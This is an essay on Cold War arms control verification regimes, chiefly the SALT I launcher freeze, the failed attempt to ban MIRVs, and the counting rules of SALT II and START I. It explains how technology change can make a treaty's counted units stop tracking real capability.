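# Arms control verification regimes overtaken by weapons technology change, and what they imply for AI verification

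## What verification regimes measure and how new technology defeats the measurement

In arms control agreements, states limit the weapons they develop, build, deploy or use. An agreement may ban a weapon outright, cap its numbers or forbid only certain uses of it. The rivals who sign these agreements rarely take each other's word, so the more ambitious agreements include a verification regime, which is the set of declarations, instruments, inspections and procedures the parties use to judge whether everyone is complying.

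*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how nuclear inspection worked to judge whether states could check an agreement on the training of large AI models. Part of this history is discouraging. Even skilled inspectors can see everything a treaty entitles them to see, and find it all in order, while the danger the treaty was meant to limit keeps growing because weapons have changed since the drafters wrote the rules.

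### From capability to judgement

States fear each other's capabilities, such as the power to destroy an opponent's missiles in a surprise attack. Satellites and inspectors cannot observe a capability directly, so negotiators write the rule about a proxy, an observable quantity that stands in for it. The counted unit is whatever the rule counts or measures, such as a launcher, a warhead or a kilogram of plutonium. Satellites or inspectors can detect signs of these units, and each government uses those signs to judge whether the other side is complying.

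Suppose two countries face each other across a narrow strait, and each fears that the other could land an army overnight. They agree that neither will own more than 40 landing ships, defined as naval vessels over 50 metres long with a ramp in the bow. When they sign, such a ship carries 200 soldiers, so each country can land at most 8,000 in one crossing, which both general staffs think is too few to hold a beach. Satellites count the hulls in the harbours, and inspectors measure the ships at the docks once a year. One spring the satellites show 41 hulls in the northern country's main port. Its government says the extra one is a car ferry in for repairs, and the southern government has to decide whether to believe that.

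Ten years later, shipyards can build a landing ship that carries 600 soldiers, so forty ships now carry 24,000. The hull counts are all correct and both countries fully comply with the treaty, but it no longer prevents an invasion.

Satellites could not verify a limit on soldiers per crossing, because that number depends on how a ship is fitted out below deck. The US–Soviet SALT agreements counted launchers for a similar reason. As the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains, nobody could verify warhead numbers without on-site inspections, which Moscow refused. Drafters can also base a rule on a weapon's purpose. As Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, the international protocol on blinding lasers sets no limit on a laser's power and instead bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Such a rule should still apply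 as lasers change, but satellites cannot verify what a designer intended.

The final judgement about compliance is political. Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, describes how analysts sort and compare the raw data, which always leaves some uncertainty, and how political leaders then decide whether the result amounts to a violation and whether it matters. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) explains that under the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side reached its own verdict and took its complaints to a joint commission, with no outside arbiter. A United Nations expert panel (2007) concluded that the final assessment of compliance rests with the member states even when an international agency does the inspecting.

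### Declarations, inspections and satellites

A declaration is a state's own report of what it has. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare the amount and location of all their nuclear material. Under the later US–Soviet treaties, each side declared the number, types and locations of the weapons they limited. A declaration proves little by itself, but it commits a government to specific figures that others can check.

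On-site inspection places people or instruments inside the other country, such as visiting teams, permanent posts outside a factory gate, or sensors at an agreed spot. Routine inspections check a declared site against its declaration. Challenge inspections cover places the state never declared, and the Chemical Weapons Convention allows them at short notice, with no right for the inspected state to refuse. The United Nations panel was cautious about how much inspections achieve. Some treaty partners use them frequently and others hardly ever, and they work only if inspectors know where to go and arrive before the evidence is gone.

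National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors. States would run them even without a treaty, for ordinary military intelligence. Treaties protect their use. In the SALT agreements of 1972, each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide its forces from them, though the text did not specify what counted as hiding. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, observed in the 1980s that the treaties never defined "national technical means" either, though they defined far more obscure terms in detail. States sometimes even altered their weapons to suit the sensors. The SALT II treaty of 1979 required visible differences between similar weapons under different limits, so that each side could tell by satellite which bombers had nuclear cruise missiles.

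Few arms control agreements have had full verification. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by level of oversight, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* project at Uppsala University. At the highest level, an outside body has access and can confirm what a state reports. At lower levels, states report on themselves unchecked or can only raise concerns with one another. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, had no oversight at all. There were 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two was New START, the last major treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, which expired in February 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Arms Control Was Eroding Long Before New START's Expiration*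 (2026).

These figures give only a rough sense of scale, because they come from a two-day research event and give an agreement of 1817 the same weight as New START. "Independent" is also a loose label, since Wan and colleagues name SALT as a product of the great era of inspection, and SALT had no inspectors. The drought of the 2000s does fit what is known of individual treaties. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 required the United States and Russia to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each by the end of 2012, but did not define which warheads to count. Woolf writes that each side declared its own number and neither could check the other's.

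*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026), another project on the same database, scores 31 agreements on six aspects of verification intensity: the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, the independence of the inspectors, whether inspections start automatically, provisions for national technical means, and how many phases the regime covers. These criteria are sensible, but a treaty could get full marks on all six even if the unit it counts has become meaningless.

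### How much verification is enough

No treaty is completely verifiable, and regime designers do not aim for that. In the 1970s the US government called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if it had high confidence of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. In the strait, a regime can miss one hidden ship and still be adequate, because that ship adds only 200 soldiers to 8,000. The regime does need to catch twenty hidden ships, which would add 4,000, but twenty ships take years to build, and satellites would probably spot the work early enough for the other side to fortify its beaches.

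Harold Brown, defense secretary under President Carter, argued that cheating small enough to hide would not be worth the political risk, and cheating large enough to matter would show up in time. SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, which quotes the argument, associates it with a "substantive" school that cared about the military effect of violations. A "legalistic" school thought every breach important, because a state that gets away with small ones may try large ones. A third group, which SIPRI calls "metaphysical", wanted proof that no cheating was happening anywhere, which no monitoring system can supply.

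Even people who accept the substantive view can disagree about what is significant. SIPRI considers a proposed ban on producing nuclear explosive material, under which verification would count as adequate if it could detect secret production of more than a tenth of the US stockpile over ten years. A cheat could then produce about one per cent of the stockpile a year, which would hardly upset the balance between two superpowers but is enough for at least 1,000 bombs a year. Brown remarked that a president accused of calling that adequate would quite likely make the front page of the *New York Times*. Better instruments do not settle this disagreement. Seismologists can calculate the odds that a network of stations will identify an underground nuclear test of a given size, but they can only guess whether a 30% chance of exposure would deter a particular government or whether it would take 90%.

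The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. Its officials believed that the Soviet Union would break provisions even where it gained nothing militarily, and that tolerating this was politically damaging. In the early 1980s the United States found a large early-warning radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed such radars only on the edge of the country, facing outward. Podvig and Woolf judge that the radar was unsuitable for directing a missile defence and that its military significance was questionable. Washington still pressed the matter hard, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation. But when officials had to defend a treaty of their own, they described a standard much like the old one. Paul Nitze, a Reagan adviser and negotiator, promised the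 Senate in 1988 "high confidence, not perfect confidence" of detecting a militarily meaningful breach.

Both standards rest on the assumption that danger comes from violations. Brown's double bind holds as long as a large gain in military power requires a large breach of the rules. The 600-soldier ship provides a large gain without breaking any rule, so the shipyard can build it in plain view and the inspectors have nothing to report.

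### Cheating, and conduct that breaks no rule

Arguments about failed treaties tend to conflate several different problems. One is that a state sometimes keeps forbidden weapons without being detected. The INF Treaty of 1987 required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-23 missiles, among others. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the United States first learned that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23s when East Germany announced in 1990 that it was scrapping some. None of the three was a party to the treaty, so it was disputable whether Moscow had broken it, but the United States had still not known about the missiles. More inspectors and better sensors are the natural remedy for this problem.

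Verification regimes do not help when everyone notices a breach and nobody responds. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it also expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. If the injured side merely rebuilds what it gave up, the cheat has little to lose. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, added that the problem is worse in treaties with many members, because a given breach threatens only some of them. Middle Eastern members of the non-proliferation treaty took little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members took little interest in Iraq's. Ifft, in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, called the response to violations probably the weakest aspect of verification regimes.

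When technology overtakes a treaty, there is no violation to detect or punish. Before the First World War, the European powers outlawed poison gas only when it was released from projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres in 1915, German troops released chlorine from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre describe as technically allowable. The canisters fell into a coverage gap because they mattered a great deal to the agreement's purpose but lay outside its rules. Only a different rule could have helped, since more inspectors would still have found no breach for sanctions to punish.

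The gas canisters used at Ypres were simple devices, so the treaty's narrow wording explains the attack at least as well as invention does. More broadly, governments in that period tended to guess wrong about machines they had barely used. The Hague Convention of 1907 banned aerial bombardment of "undefended" cities, but its drafters did not foresee how little air defences would protect other cities.

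### How technology overtakes a regime

Since then, new technology has undone the link between rule and capability in several ways:

- The counted unit stops tracking capability, as when the launchers that SALT I limited came to hold missiles with several warheads each.
- Weapons programmes stop needing the forbidden activity, as when laboratories under the nuclear test bans turned from explosions to simulation.
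- The list omits the new item, as the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists omitted the Novichok nerve agents until a decision of 2019.
- Production leaves the monitored sites, and inspectors go on checking declared plants while the work that matters happens elsewhere.
- A new weapon fits no definition in the treaty, and the parties have to argue over whether the rules reach it at all.

The fourth item overlaps with ordinary cheating, since a state that hides a plant has usually broken its duty to declare it. It belongs on the list because the design of a regime can also cause inspectors to miss the plant. The older nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and, by Baker's account, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

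Closing a gap requires the parties to agree, which is slow. *How Emerging Technology Is Breaking Arms Control* (Nelson, 2022) describes working groups of technologists and diplomats who cannot update their lists of controlled goods as fast as new goods appear. Certain 3D printers, for instance, are uncontrolled until someone adds them to a list. Controls written in haste can also cover too much. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, tried to control software for breaking into computer networks, but its wording was so broad that it also covered the tools companies use to find and patch their own security holes. The companies objected, and the US government had to renegotiate the controls.

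## SALT I: limits on missile launchers in the years of multiple warheads

On 26 May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The ABM Treaty restricted defences against ballistic missiles. The Interim Agreement froze each side's long-range missile launchers for five years while negotiators worked on a more complete agreement. The United States was already replacing single-warhead missiles with ones that carried several warheads, and the Interim Agreement did nothing to stop this.

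### What the Interim Agreement froze

SALT I counted launchers, meaning the silos that hold land-based missiles and the tubes that hold missiles aboard submarines. Article I of the text, in the National Academies' *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, barred both sides from starting to build new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. It let each side keep the silos it had or was already building, without giving a number. The Federation of American Scientists' history *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts the totals at 1,054 for the United States and an estimated 1,618 for the Soviet Union.

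A protocol capped the United States at 710 launch tubes on 44 modern submarines and the Soviet Union at 950 tubes on 62. Both started lower, at 656 and 740 tubes, and could add more only by scrapping an equal number of older launchers. The United States would have to give up 54 old silos to gain 54 tubes, so its total of silos and tubes would stay at 1,710. The Soviet total started at 2,358.

Launchers were suited to monitoring by satellite because a silo takes a long time to dig and cannot move, and missile submarines come out of a few known shipyards. According to FAS, researchers had looked hard for ways to check an agreement without entering the other side's territory. Article V relied on national technical means alone. The US delegation stressed that the ban on concealment covered submarines at their berths and during fitting out, since a roof over the dock would make the count unreliable.

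The drafters also tried to stop each side from replacing small missiles with large ones. Article II forbade converting silos for light or older ICBMs into silos for modern heavy ones. An agreed statement ruled out any significant increase in silo dimensions, and the two chief negotiators took "significant" to mean more than 10 to 15 per cent. The Soviet delegation declined to agree on a definition of a heavy missile, so the United States announced its own on the day of signature.

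The agreement did not cover bombers or the number of warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. It also did not cover mobile land-based missiles. Article IV let both sides modernise and replace the missiles in their permitted launchers, so a government could replace a single-warhead missile in a silo with one that carried three warheads and still comply.

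### How one missile carries several warheads

The first ICBMs carried one warhead each. *Diplomatic and Strategic Impact of Multiple Warhead Missiles* (1969), a House Committee on Foreign Affairs report on hearings with 15 witnesses, describes the first multiple-warhead design, the multiple re-entry vehicle (MRV), as a cluster of warheads that fall together on a single target. A re-entry vehicle is the heat-resistant casing that carries a warhead back down through the atmosphere.

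The next step was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV). The rocket's main stages lift a small powered platform, the "bus", into space with the warheads on board. The bus adjusts its heading and speed, then releases one warhead, which has no engine and coasts to its target. The bus then fires its thrusters to shift its path slightly and releases the next one. A small change of speed in space moves the point of impact a long way, so warheads from one missile can hit widely separated targets.

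The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)*, which introduces a declassified official history, traces the bus to Able-Star and Transtage, two vehicles from the space programme that put several satellites into different orbits. By the early 1960s weapons laboratories had also designed small thermonuclear warheads. In 1966 the United States decided to enlarge the third stage of the Minuteman, its main ICBM, which gave the missile enough lift to carry several of them. Each warhead on the resulting Minuteman III yielded about 170 kilotons, compared with 1.2 megatons for the single warhead on the Minuteman I, but a smaller warhead could still destroy a silo if it landed close enough.

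John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told the House subcommittee that the purpose of sending warheads on separate paths was to get through Soviet missile defences. The Soviet Union was building an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system around Moscow, and one large defensive explosion in space might destroy a cluster of MRVs. Warheads on separate paths would be too far apart for that. The declassified history also lists a stronger first-strike capability as an expected benefit, meaning a greater ability to destroy the opponent's missiles before they can be launched.

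In a silo, a heavy lid covers the missile, and a nose cone on top of the missile covers the warheads. A satellite photograph shows the lid, the fence and the access road, which look the same whatever is under the nose cone. A single "hole", as the House Committee on Foreign Affairs put it, might contain one warhead or more than a dozen. The only sure way to count the warheads was for one country to take the shielding off its missiles and let the other look.

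Flight tests were much easier to observe, because radars and other sensors could follow the separate vehicles as they left the bus. Any ban therefore had to come before a country had tested its MIRVs enough to trust them. After that, the country could install them unseen, and its rival would have to assume that it had. The House subcommittee called this the "point of no return".

### The arithmetic of a first strike

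Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead aimed at a silo destroys it with probability 0.7. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker must fire all 1,000 missiles to target every silo. The attacker destroys about 700 missiles and has none left, while the victim still has about 300.

If every missile carries three warheads, the attacker can aim two at each silo. This takes 2,000 warheads, or about 667 missiles. Each silo has a 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 chance of surviving both warheads, so the attack destroys about 910 silos.

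| | One warhead per missile | Three warheads per missile |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers on each side before the attack | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Warheads aimed at each silo | 1 | 2 |
| Missiles the attacker fires | 1,000 | about 667 |
| Silos the attack destroys | about 700 | about 910 |
| Missiles the victim has left | about 300 | about 90 |
| Missiles the attacker has left | 0 | about 333 |

More generally, if each missile carries m warheads, the attacker aims k of them at each silo, and each has a chance p of destroying it, then each missile the attacker fires destroys on average m × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / k of the victim's missiles. With one warhead per missile, this average can never exceed p, so the attacker always uses up its own missiles faster than it destroys the victim's. With three warheads per missile and two aimed at each silo, the average is about 1.37, so the side that shoots first destroys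 more missiles than it fires. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, later wrote in *A New Approach to Arms Control*, published in Time, that an attacker would probably want two warheads for each target, to allow for malfunctions and misses. Without MIRVs, aiming two warheads at each target would leave half the silos in the example unattacked.

Article I's freeze on silos made this slightly worse. Without it, a country that feared for its missiles might have dug more silos to give the attacker more targets.

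The example leaves out submarines and bombers, which could retaliate even if every silo were destroyed. The Defense Department's official history *SALT II* reports that National Security Council (NSC) analysts argued in 1972 that the submarines would keep the balance stable even if the Minuteman force became vulnerable. The Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that the Soviet Union could carry out the strike in the example, given the reliability and accuracy of the SS-9, its largest missile. On the American side, James Schlesinger, defense secretary in 1974, thought the MIRV warheads on the Poseidon submarine missile were too weak and inaccurate to destroy silos. A kill probability of 0.7 was therefore more a forecast than a description of 1972. But both sides were improving their missiles' accuracy, and the agreement did not limit it.

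### The attempt to ban MIRVs

*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016), a history based on American archives, reports that President Johnson authorised the MIRV programme in January 1965. Two years later, State Department experts proposed a ban on testing any new kind of strategic weapon, which would have covered MIRVs without naming them. The Joint Chiefs insisted that a MIRV test ban would need on-site inspection, although there was evidence that satellites could monitor one.

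The United States first flight-tested a MIRV on 16 August 1968. Johnson was about to open talks with Moscow, and the delegation's instructions left room for a ban by requiring it to refer any Soviet offer to halt MIRV testing to Washington. Four days after the test, Soviet troops began invading Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not happen.

Nixon took office in January 1969 but did not open exploratory talks until November. Meanwhile, the United States kept testing MIRVs. It had flown the Minuteman with them seven times by June 1969 and had another 21 flights scheduled for the following year. In the House, 113 members backed resolutions for a mutual freeze on testing and deployment. Gerard Smith, who headed the US arms control agency and would lead the SALT delegation, proposed that both sides "stop where we are", with no new ICBM launchers, no MIRVs and no missile defences. He told the National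 Security Council that summer that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency calculated that 400 Soviet SS-9s with eight warheads each could send 3,200 warheads against the Minuteman silos. Nixon would not let Smith present the proposal to the Soviets.

In October 1969 the House subcommittee concluded that neither country had yet passed the point of no return, but that time was very short. It urged the administration to give a MIRV freeze high priority in SALT. When the exploratory talks opened in Helsinki the next month, the American delegation had orders not to raise the subject. The Soviet delegation did not raise it either before the talks ended in December.

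By March 1970 State Department officials could see that the chance to ban MIRVs was shrinking. Spiers (1970) argued for keeping a ban as an option in *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a secret memorandum from the department's politico-military bureau. He warned that without limits the Soviet Union could have up to 4,600 re-entry vehicles by the end of the decade, 3,300 of them able to destroy silos, while American plans called for more than 7,000 by 1976. A ban on deployment alone would require random inspection of warheads on deployed missiles, which Moscow would almost certainly refuse, but a ban on flight tests could work. Spiers recognized that Moscow might refuse a test ban too, because the United States had tested enough to deploy MIRVs with confidence and the Soviet Union had not.

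Later that month Kissinger (1970), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 49*, ordered officials to prepare four options for the American position, only one of which banned MIRVs. The main talks opened in April in Vienna, where each side proposed a MIRV ban that favored itself.

The American version of a MIRV ban prohibited testing and deployment, with on-site inspection, but allowed production. It would have left the Soviet Union without a proven MIRV while the United States could keep producing and storing one it had already tested. The Soviet version prohibited production and deployment, without on-site inspection, but allowed testing, which would have let Soviet engineers catch up. It thus allowed the one activity that each side could easily observe and banned production, which satellites cannot see inside a factory.

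In an interview archived by the broadcaster WGBH, a former member of the US delegation recalled asking Washington to let him add a production ban to the American offer while keeping the rest, including on-site inspection. Washington refused. He thought the offer was plainly unacceptable to the Soviets without the production ban.

The United States finished its MIRV tests in the summer of 1970. The Air Force began putting Minuteman IIIs into silos that year, although Kieninger dates the first deployment to 1971 or 1972. In June 1970 John McCloy, who chaired the president's advisory committee on arms control, warned Nixon that if a MIRV ban was dropped from the package now, it probably could not be negotiated later.

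In January 1971 Kissinger bypassed the delegation and proposed a simpler bargain to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. According to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, the United States would accept a treaty on missile defences if the Soviet Union started no new ICBM silos and kept negotiating about offensive weapons. The two governments announced an understanding along these lines on 20 May 1971. McCloy wrote to Nixon that month that simple ceilings on missile numbers would open a new competition in MIRVs. The text that Nixon and Brezhnev signed a year later does not mention MIRVs.

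### Why the ban failed

Nixon and Kissinger wanted to keep the American lead in multiple warheads. In October 1969 Nixon told Kissinger that MIRVs were the one issue on which he really wanted to hold the line. Kissinger assured the Senate in June 1972 that the American lead in warheads would last for the term of the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. His deputy, Alexander Haig, wrote to Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, that the missiles SALT permitted the United States carried about 5,900 warheads, against about 3,700 for the Soviet Union. The United States was therefore ahead by more than half in warheads, although the Soviet Union had over a third more launchers, which were what the agreement counted.

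Officials also doubted that they could verify a ban. Witnesses before the House subcommittee listed several ways to test a MIRV in secret. A country could fly the bus but release only one vehicle, launch from deep inside its territory where foreign sensors had a partial view, or hide the vehicles in a cloud of chaff, the metal strips that confuse radar. Supporters of a ban had answers to some of these problems. They wanted to prohibit tests of all multiple warheads, including the simpler MRVs, and Spiers suggested allowing only test flights announced in advance and made on agreed ranges. McCloy's committee and Kissinger's own scientific advisers judged that American intelligence could monitor a ban on both MIRVs and missile defences without inspectors on the ground.

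That makes the demand for on-site inspection look suspicious. Kieninger argues that the White House attached it because Moscow was certain to refuse. Michael Krepon agrees in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), adding that the conditions also included inspecting Soviet air-defence missiles and dismantling early-warning radars. He quotes Kissinger, who wrote in his memoirs that the proposal gave the administration a "positive public posture" of having favoured comprehensive limits. Nixon had spoken of inspection as something to trade as early as 1969. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* record him telling officials to raise it and to get something in return if they gave it up.

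The administration instead blamed the Soviet counterproposal. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), briefing notes in defence of the agreements, say that the United States had tried to limit the activities that were easiest to verify, and that Moscow had answered with a production ban that nobody could check. This is a fair criticism of the Soviet offer, but it does not explain why Washington refused to let its delegation add a production ban to the American offer.

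Bargaining within the US government pushed in the same direction. The State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting* records that in 1969 General Allison, speaking for the Joint Chiefs, objected that a MIRV ban meant controlling technology, which was "neither feasible nor desirable". The Pentagon also had an interest in the Soviet Union keeping the missile defences that MIRVs were supposed to defeat. David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, wrote to Kissinger in July 1970 that MIRVs would be easier to justify to Congress if the Soviet Union kept a system around its capital. When the National Security Council reviewed the four options in April 1970, each department argued for its own, and Kissinger later compared the session to a Kabuki play. The offer made in Vienna let the administration tell Congress that it had proposed a ban, while the Pentagon kept its MIRV programme.

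Of these explanations, the wish to keep the lead is best supported by the documents, because Nixon and Kissinger stated it privately as well as in public. Doubts about verification gave them a respectable reason to ask for terms that Moscow would reject. MIRVs did not surprise any of the negotiators.

Whether Moscow would have accepted better terms remains uncertain. The former delegate in the WGBH interview said senior Soviet officials had told him they believed their government would have agreed to a test ban, even with the Americans ahead. Raymond Garthoff, chief of staff of the US delegation, was less hopeful about the prospects in 1970. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he said that a ban was still barely possible when SALT began, but that once the United States had a deployable MIRV, the Soviet Union could not agree without a great sacrifice. The Soviet offer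 of April 1970, which would not have restricted testing, fits Garthoff's view. If he is right, the delay after August 1968 was a large part of why no ban was agreed, because every month of testing made a ban a greater sacrifice for Moscow.

### After 1972

The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in the summer of 1973 and deploying them in 1974. According to Kieninger, it then added about 500 warheads a year to its ICBM force. *Reflections the SALT Process*, an article from the later debate over the SALT II treaty, quotes a defender of the treaty as saying that both countries had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972. Relative to Haig's figures, that is an increase of about half for the United States and about four-fifths for the Soviet Union, in years when the launcher freeze was supposed to restrain the competition.

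In April 1973, before the Soviet Union had deployed any MIRVs, Kissinger wrote to Nixon that unlimited MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. The next month he asked Brezhnev to stop testing them on land-based missiles, which would have left the United States with MIRVs on its ICBMs and the Soviet Union with none on its own. Brezhnev refused. Kissinger privately called the American position so cynical that he was embarrassed to present it.

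In December 1974 Henry Kissinger told reporters that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off without MIRVs. In a 1983 essay in Time he wrote that they had "doomed the SALT approach", because equal numbers of missiles no longer protected either side from a surprise attack. He gave three reasons for having gone ahead: MIRVs were the only strategic offensive programme with funding in the Vietnam years, the administration doubted that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American silos, and the Soviet side had ignored American hints about a ban.

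Kissinger had seen the danger by 1970, although his 1974 remark suggests an oversight. Krepon, on Arms Control Wonk, cites a memorandum of 13 July 1970 in which Kissinger explained to Nixon how American ICBMs would become vulnerable once the Soviet Union followed with its own MIRVs. The notes to the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970* describe what is probably the same paper. An aide who passed on the draft wrote that its forecast was so bleak that one might wonder why the United States would want a SALT agreement at all. Nixon called the paper very thoughtful and wanted almost nobody else to see it.

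Kissinger still defended the freeze, and part of his defence holds up. He wrote in Time that the totals matched the forces the Pentagon had chosen long before the talks, and that the United States kept a large advantage in warheads and aircraft. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* make the same case more bluntly. The United States had no strategic offensive programme under way except MIRVs and no plans for more land-based missiles, while the Soviet Union was adding about 200 ICBMs a year. Five more years at that rate would have meant another 1,000 silos, each of which could later have held a missile with MIRVs. Nobody can know whether Moscow would have kept up that pace, but a freeze that stopped it required the United States to give up very little. Officials still expected this argument to be unpopular. Marshall Wright, who handled relations with Congress, predicted that 95 per cent of Americans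 would ask why their own country had not had a programme.

The defence is weaker on what the frozen silos could hold. Spiers estimated that the large Soviet missile could lift seven times the payload of a Minuteman, so MIRVs stood to give the Soviet force more warheads per silo than the American one. The freeze kept that advantage in place, and only the American head start in technology offset it. The House subcommittee had considered a similar bargain in October 1969, with limits based on silo size or payload. It thought such an agreement would be better than none, and expected both countries to concentrate on whatever the agreement left unrestricted.

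## Later nuclear treaties: counting warheads and providing for new kinds of weapon

In November 1974 President Ford and Leonid Brezhnev met in Vladivostok and agreed on the outline of a treaty to replace the Interim Agreement, which had frozen the number of launchers without limiting what went into them. Each side could have a combined total of up to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, and no more than 1,320 of the launchers could hold missiles with MIRVs.

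The new ceiling did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The following year, Firmage and Henry pointed out in *Vladivostok and Beyond* that the Soviet Union had 1,410 warheads on its silo-based missiles and could have 6,700 or more by 1985 without breaking the agreement.

### SALT II and the type rule

Satellite images also could not show which silos held MIRVed missiles, so the SALT II treaty of June 1979 counted missiles and launchers by type. Once a country had flight-tested a missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them, even if some carried a single warhead. Once a launcher had held or fired a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counted too. According to the Federation of American Scientists' history of the talks, these rules were meant to make the MIRV limits easier to verify. Each side could track flight tests by radar and identify silo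 designs by satellite, without having to inspect the missiles up close.

A type rule overcounts whenever a missile or silo holds less than its type allows, and this problem arose before SALT II was finished. In 1976 Fred Iklé, head of the US arms control agency, told Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* that the Soviet delegation would accept counting by type except at two missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. The fields had 180 silos of the design associated with the MIRVed SS-19, but some held the older SS-11, which had no MIRVs. American intelligence had no hard evidence of the mix, and the Soviet delegation said most of the missiles had no MIRVs. SALT II still counted all 180 silos as MIRVed.

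SALT II kept the limit of 1,320 but counted bombers with long-range cruise missiles towards it. Within that total, The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* sets limits of 1,200 for MIRVed missiles and 820 for MIRVed ICBMs. The treaty also capped the number of warheads per missile. Existing types of ICBM could carry no more warheads than they had flown with by 1 May 1979, which was ten for the largest Soviet missile. Each side could introduce one new type of ICBM, with up to ten warheads, and submarine missiles could carry up to fourteen.

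The agreed statements in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979) dealt with one way of hiding a MIRV test that had worried Congress ten years earlier. Every manoeuvre to aim and release a warhead now counted, even if no warhead was released. The two sides also agreed not to fit existing MIRVed ICBMs with lighter re-entry vehicles than they had already tested.

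SALT II had no inspectors. To check compliance, each side used its own satellites and radars and listened to telemetry, the data a missile transmits by radio during a test. The treaty banned encrypting telemetry where this would impede verification, but as Woolf points out, it did not specify which data the other side needed, so the country doing the testing decided this for itself.

A country could follow every rule and still have 8,200 warheads on its ICBMs alone by filling its 820 places with ten-warhead missiles. A separate protocol covered long-range cruise missiles on land and at sea, but it banned their deployment only until the end of 1981. The count excluded the Soviet Backfire bomber in return for a Soviet assurance about how many the country would build each year.

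The definition of a "new type" also caused a dispute. An ICBM was new if it differed from existing ones in its number of stages or kind of fuel, or by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight (roughly the weight of everything the missile carries on its front end). In the 1980s the Soviet Union tested two missiles that seemed new to the United States. It declared one as its permitted new type and described the other, the SS-25, as a modernised SS-13. The United States called the SS-25 a violation, partly because it calculated that the missile's throw-weight exceeded the SS-13's by more than 5 per cent.

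The Senate never voted on SALT II, because Carter asked it to delay after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would observe the treaty anyway, but Reagan abandoned its limits in 1986.

### START I: warheads by attribution

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, which the two countries signed in July 1991, limited warheads directly. According to the U.S. Department of State's *START Treaty*, each side could have 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, with at most 4,900 of the warheads on ballistic missiles. The parties counted "attributed" warheads by adding up the numbers that a rule assigned to each missile or bomber. They listed the numbers for existing missile types in a memorandum. A new type received the highest number of warheads it had flown with.

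A government could have exploited this by testing a large missile with only two warheads and adding more in a crisis. The drafters therefore set a minimum warhead count for most new types, based on 40 per cent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of its lightest tested re-entry vehicle. If a missile could lift 4,000 kilograms and its lightest re-entry vehicle weighed 300 kilograms, the result would be 1,600 / 300 = 5.3, so the missile would count as carrying at least five warheads.

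A country could also lower the number of warheads attributed to an existing missile type by removing some, up to a total of 1,250. If it removed more than two from each missile, it had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one, which made it harder to put the warheads back.

Telemetry mattered more than it had under SALT II because flight tests determined the warhead count for new missile types. START I required each side to broadcast its telemetry without encryption, apart from a few exempted flights, and to hand over the tapes afterwards. Woolf counts twelve kinds of on-site inspection under the treaty. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could arrive at short notice and choose a deployed missile to inspect. The host could partly shield the front end, as long as the inspectors could see that it held no more warheads than the number attributed to it. American inspectors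 kept a permanent post outside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, with scales and measuring equipment at the gate, to count mobile missiles as they left.

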